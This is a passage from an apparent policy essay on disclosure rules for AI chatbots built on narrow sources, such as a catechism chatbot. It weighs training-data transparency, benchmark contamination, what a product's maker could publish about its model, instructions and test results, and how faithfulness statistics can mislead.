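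A detailed list would still help people who can test a model. If it showed that a developer had used a certain church's website, researchers could ask the model to complete distinctive phrases from the site. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a court brief in which AI researchers give another reason for disclosure. Undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions in training. A high score may then reflect memory instead of ability, so the test reports that xAI prefers are easier to trust when researchers know what the model was trained on.

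Disclosure also has a justification besides prediction. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about systems that shape the information it receives. On that view, people are entitled to basic facts about a model's origins as citizens as well as customers. But this doesn't explain how reading a developer's web page would help a user of a catechism chatbot judge its answers.

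### What a product's maker could publish

A user of a narrow-source product would learn more from a short disclosure by its maker. The maker already has most of the information, and none of it requires access to the developer's corpus:

| What the maker publishes | What it would tell a user | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version of the general model | Whose corpus and post-training the product inherits | How the maker's additions change the answers |
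| List of documents, with editions and dates | What the search can find | Which passages the model used |
| Standing instructions | Whether the maker tells it to abstain or take a side | How often the model obeys |
| Results on off-source questions | How often it adds outside facts when it should abstain | What it adds when it has a relevant passage |
| Results with altered passages | How often it follows the source against its training | Subtler changes of emphasis |

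The name of the model is the easiest thing to disclose. It would let users find the developer's EU summary and other people's tests of the model, such as those for religious or political slant. It would also show when a maker had switched models, as Longbeard did several times. Makers who object that their choice of supplier is a trade secret have a weak argument when, as with Composer 2, a programmer can learn the name by reading their own computer's traffic. A maker whose product contacts the model only from its own server has a better chance of keeping the name secret, but its users then have more need to be told.

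Makers have better reasons to withhold their standing instructions. The full text may include security rules, and publishing it could help people get around them. Makers could leave those rules out of a summary and still tell users, for example, that the chatbot must present church teaching without mentioning dissent.

Test results would be the best evidence about the answers, provided the maker reports how many questions it asked and what kind. Suppose a catechism chatbot adds outside facts in 6 of 300 answers to questions that its source doesn't cover. The observed rate is 2%, but the true rate for such questions could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 4.3%. Advertising the chatbot as "98% faithful" would omit that range and suggest that the result also applied to questions about forgiveness or to users who write in Korean. Workado's 98.3% was similarly misleading because it was a real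 result for a different kind of text.

Makers could also run several tests and publish only the best result, or withdraw from an outside test that goes badly. A rule could require them to register the questions beforehand, as the Stanford researchers did, and to report every run. Regulators could then repeat a sample of the tests themselves.

Testing would cost a small maker more than naming a model. Ali's report put the price of building a Bhagavad Gita chatbot at under $10, and paying a scholar to write and grade 300 questions would cost far more. A fair rule might require every maker to name its model and documents, and require test results only from those who advertise that their answers come only from those documents.
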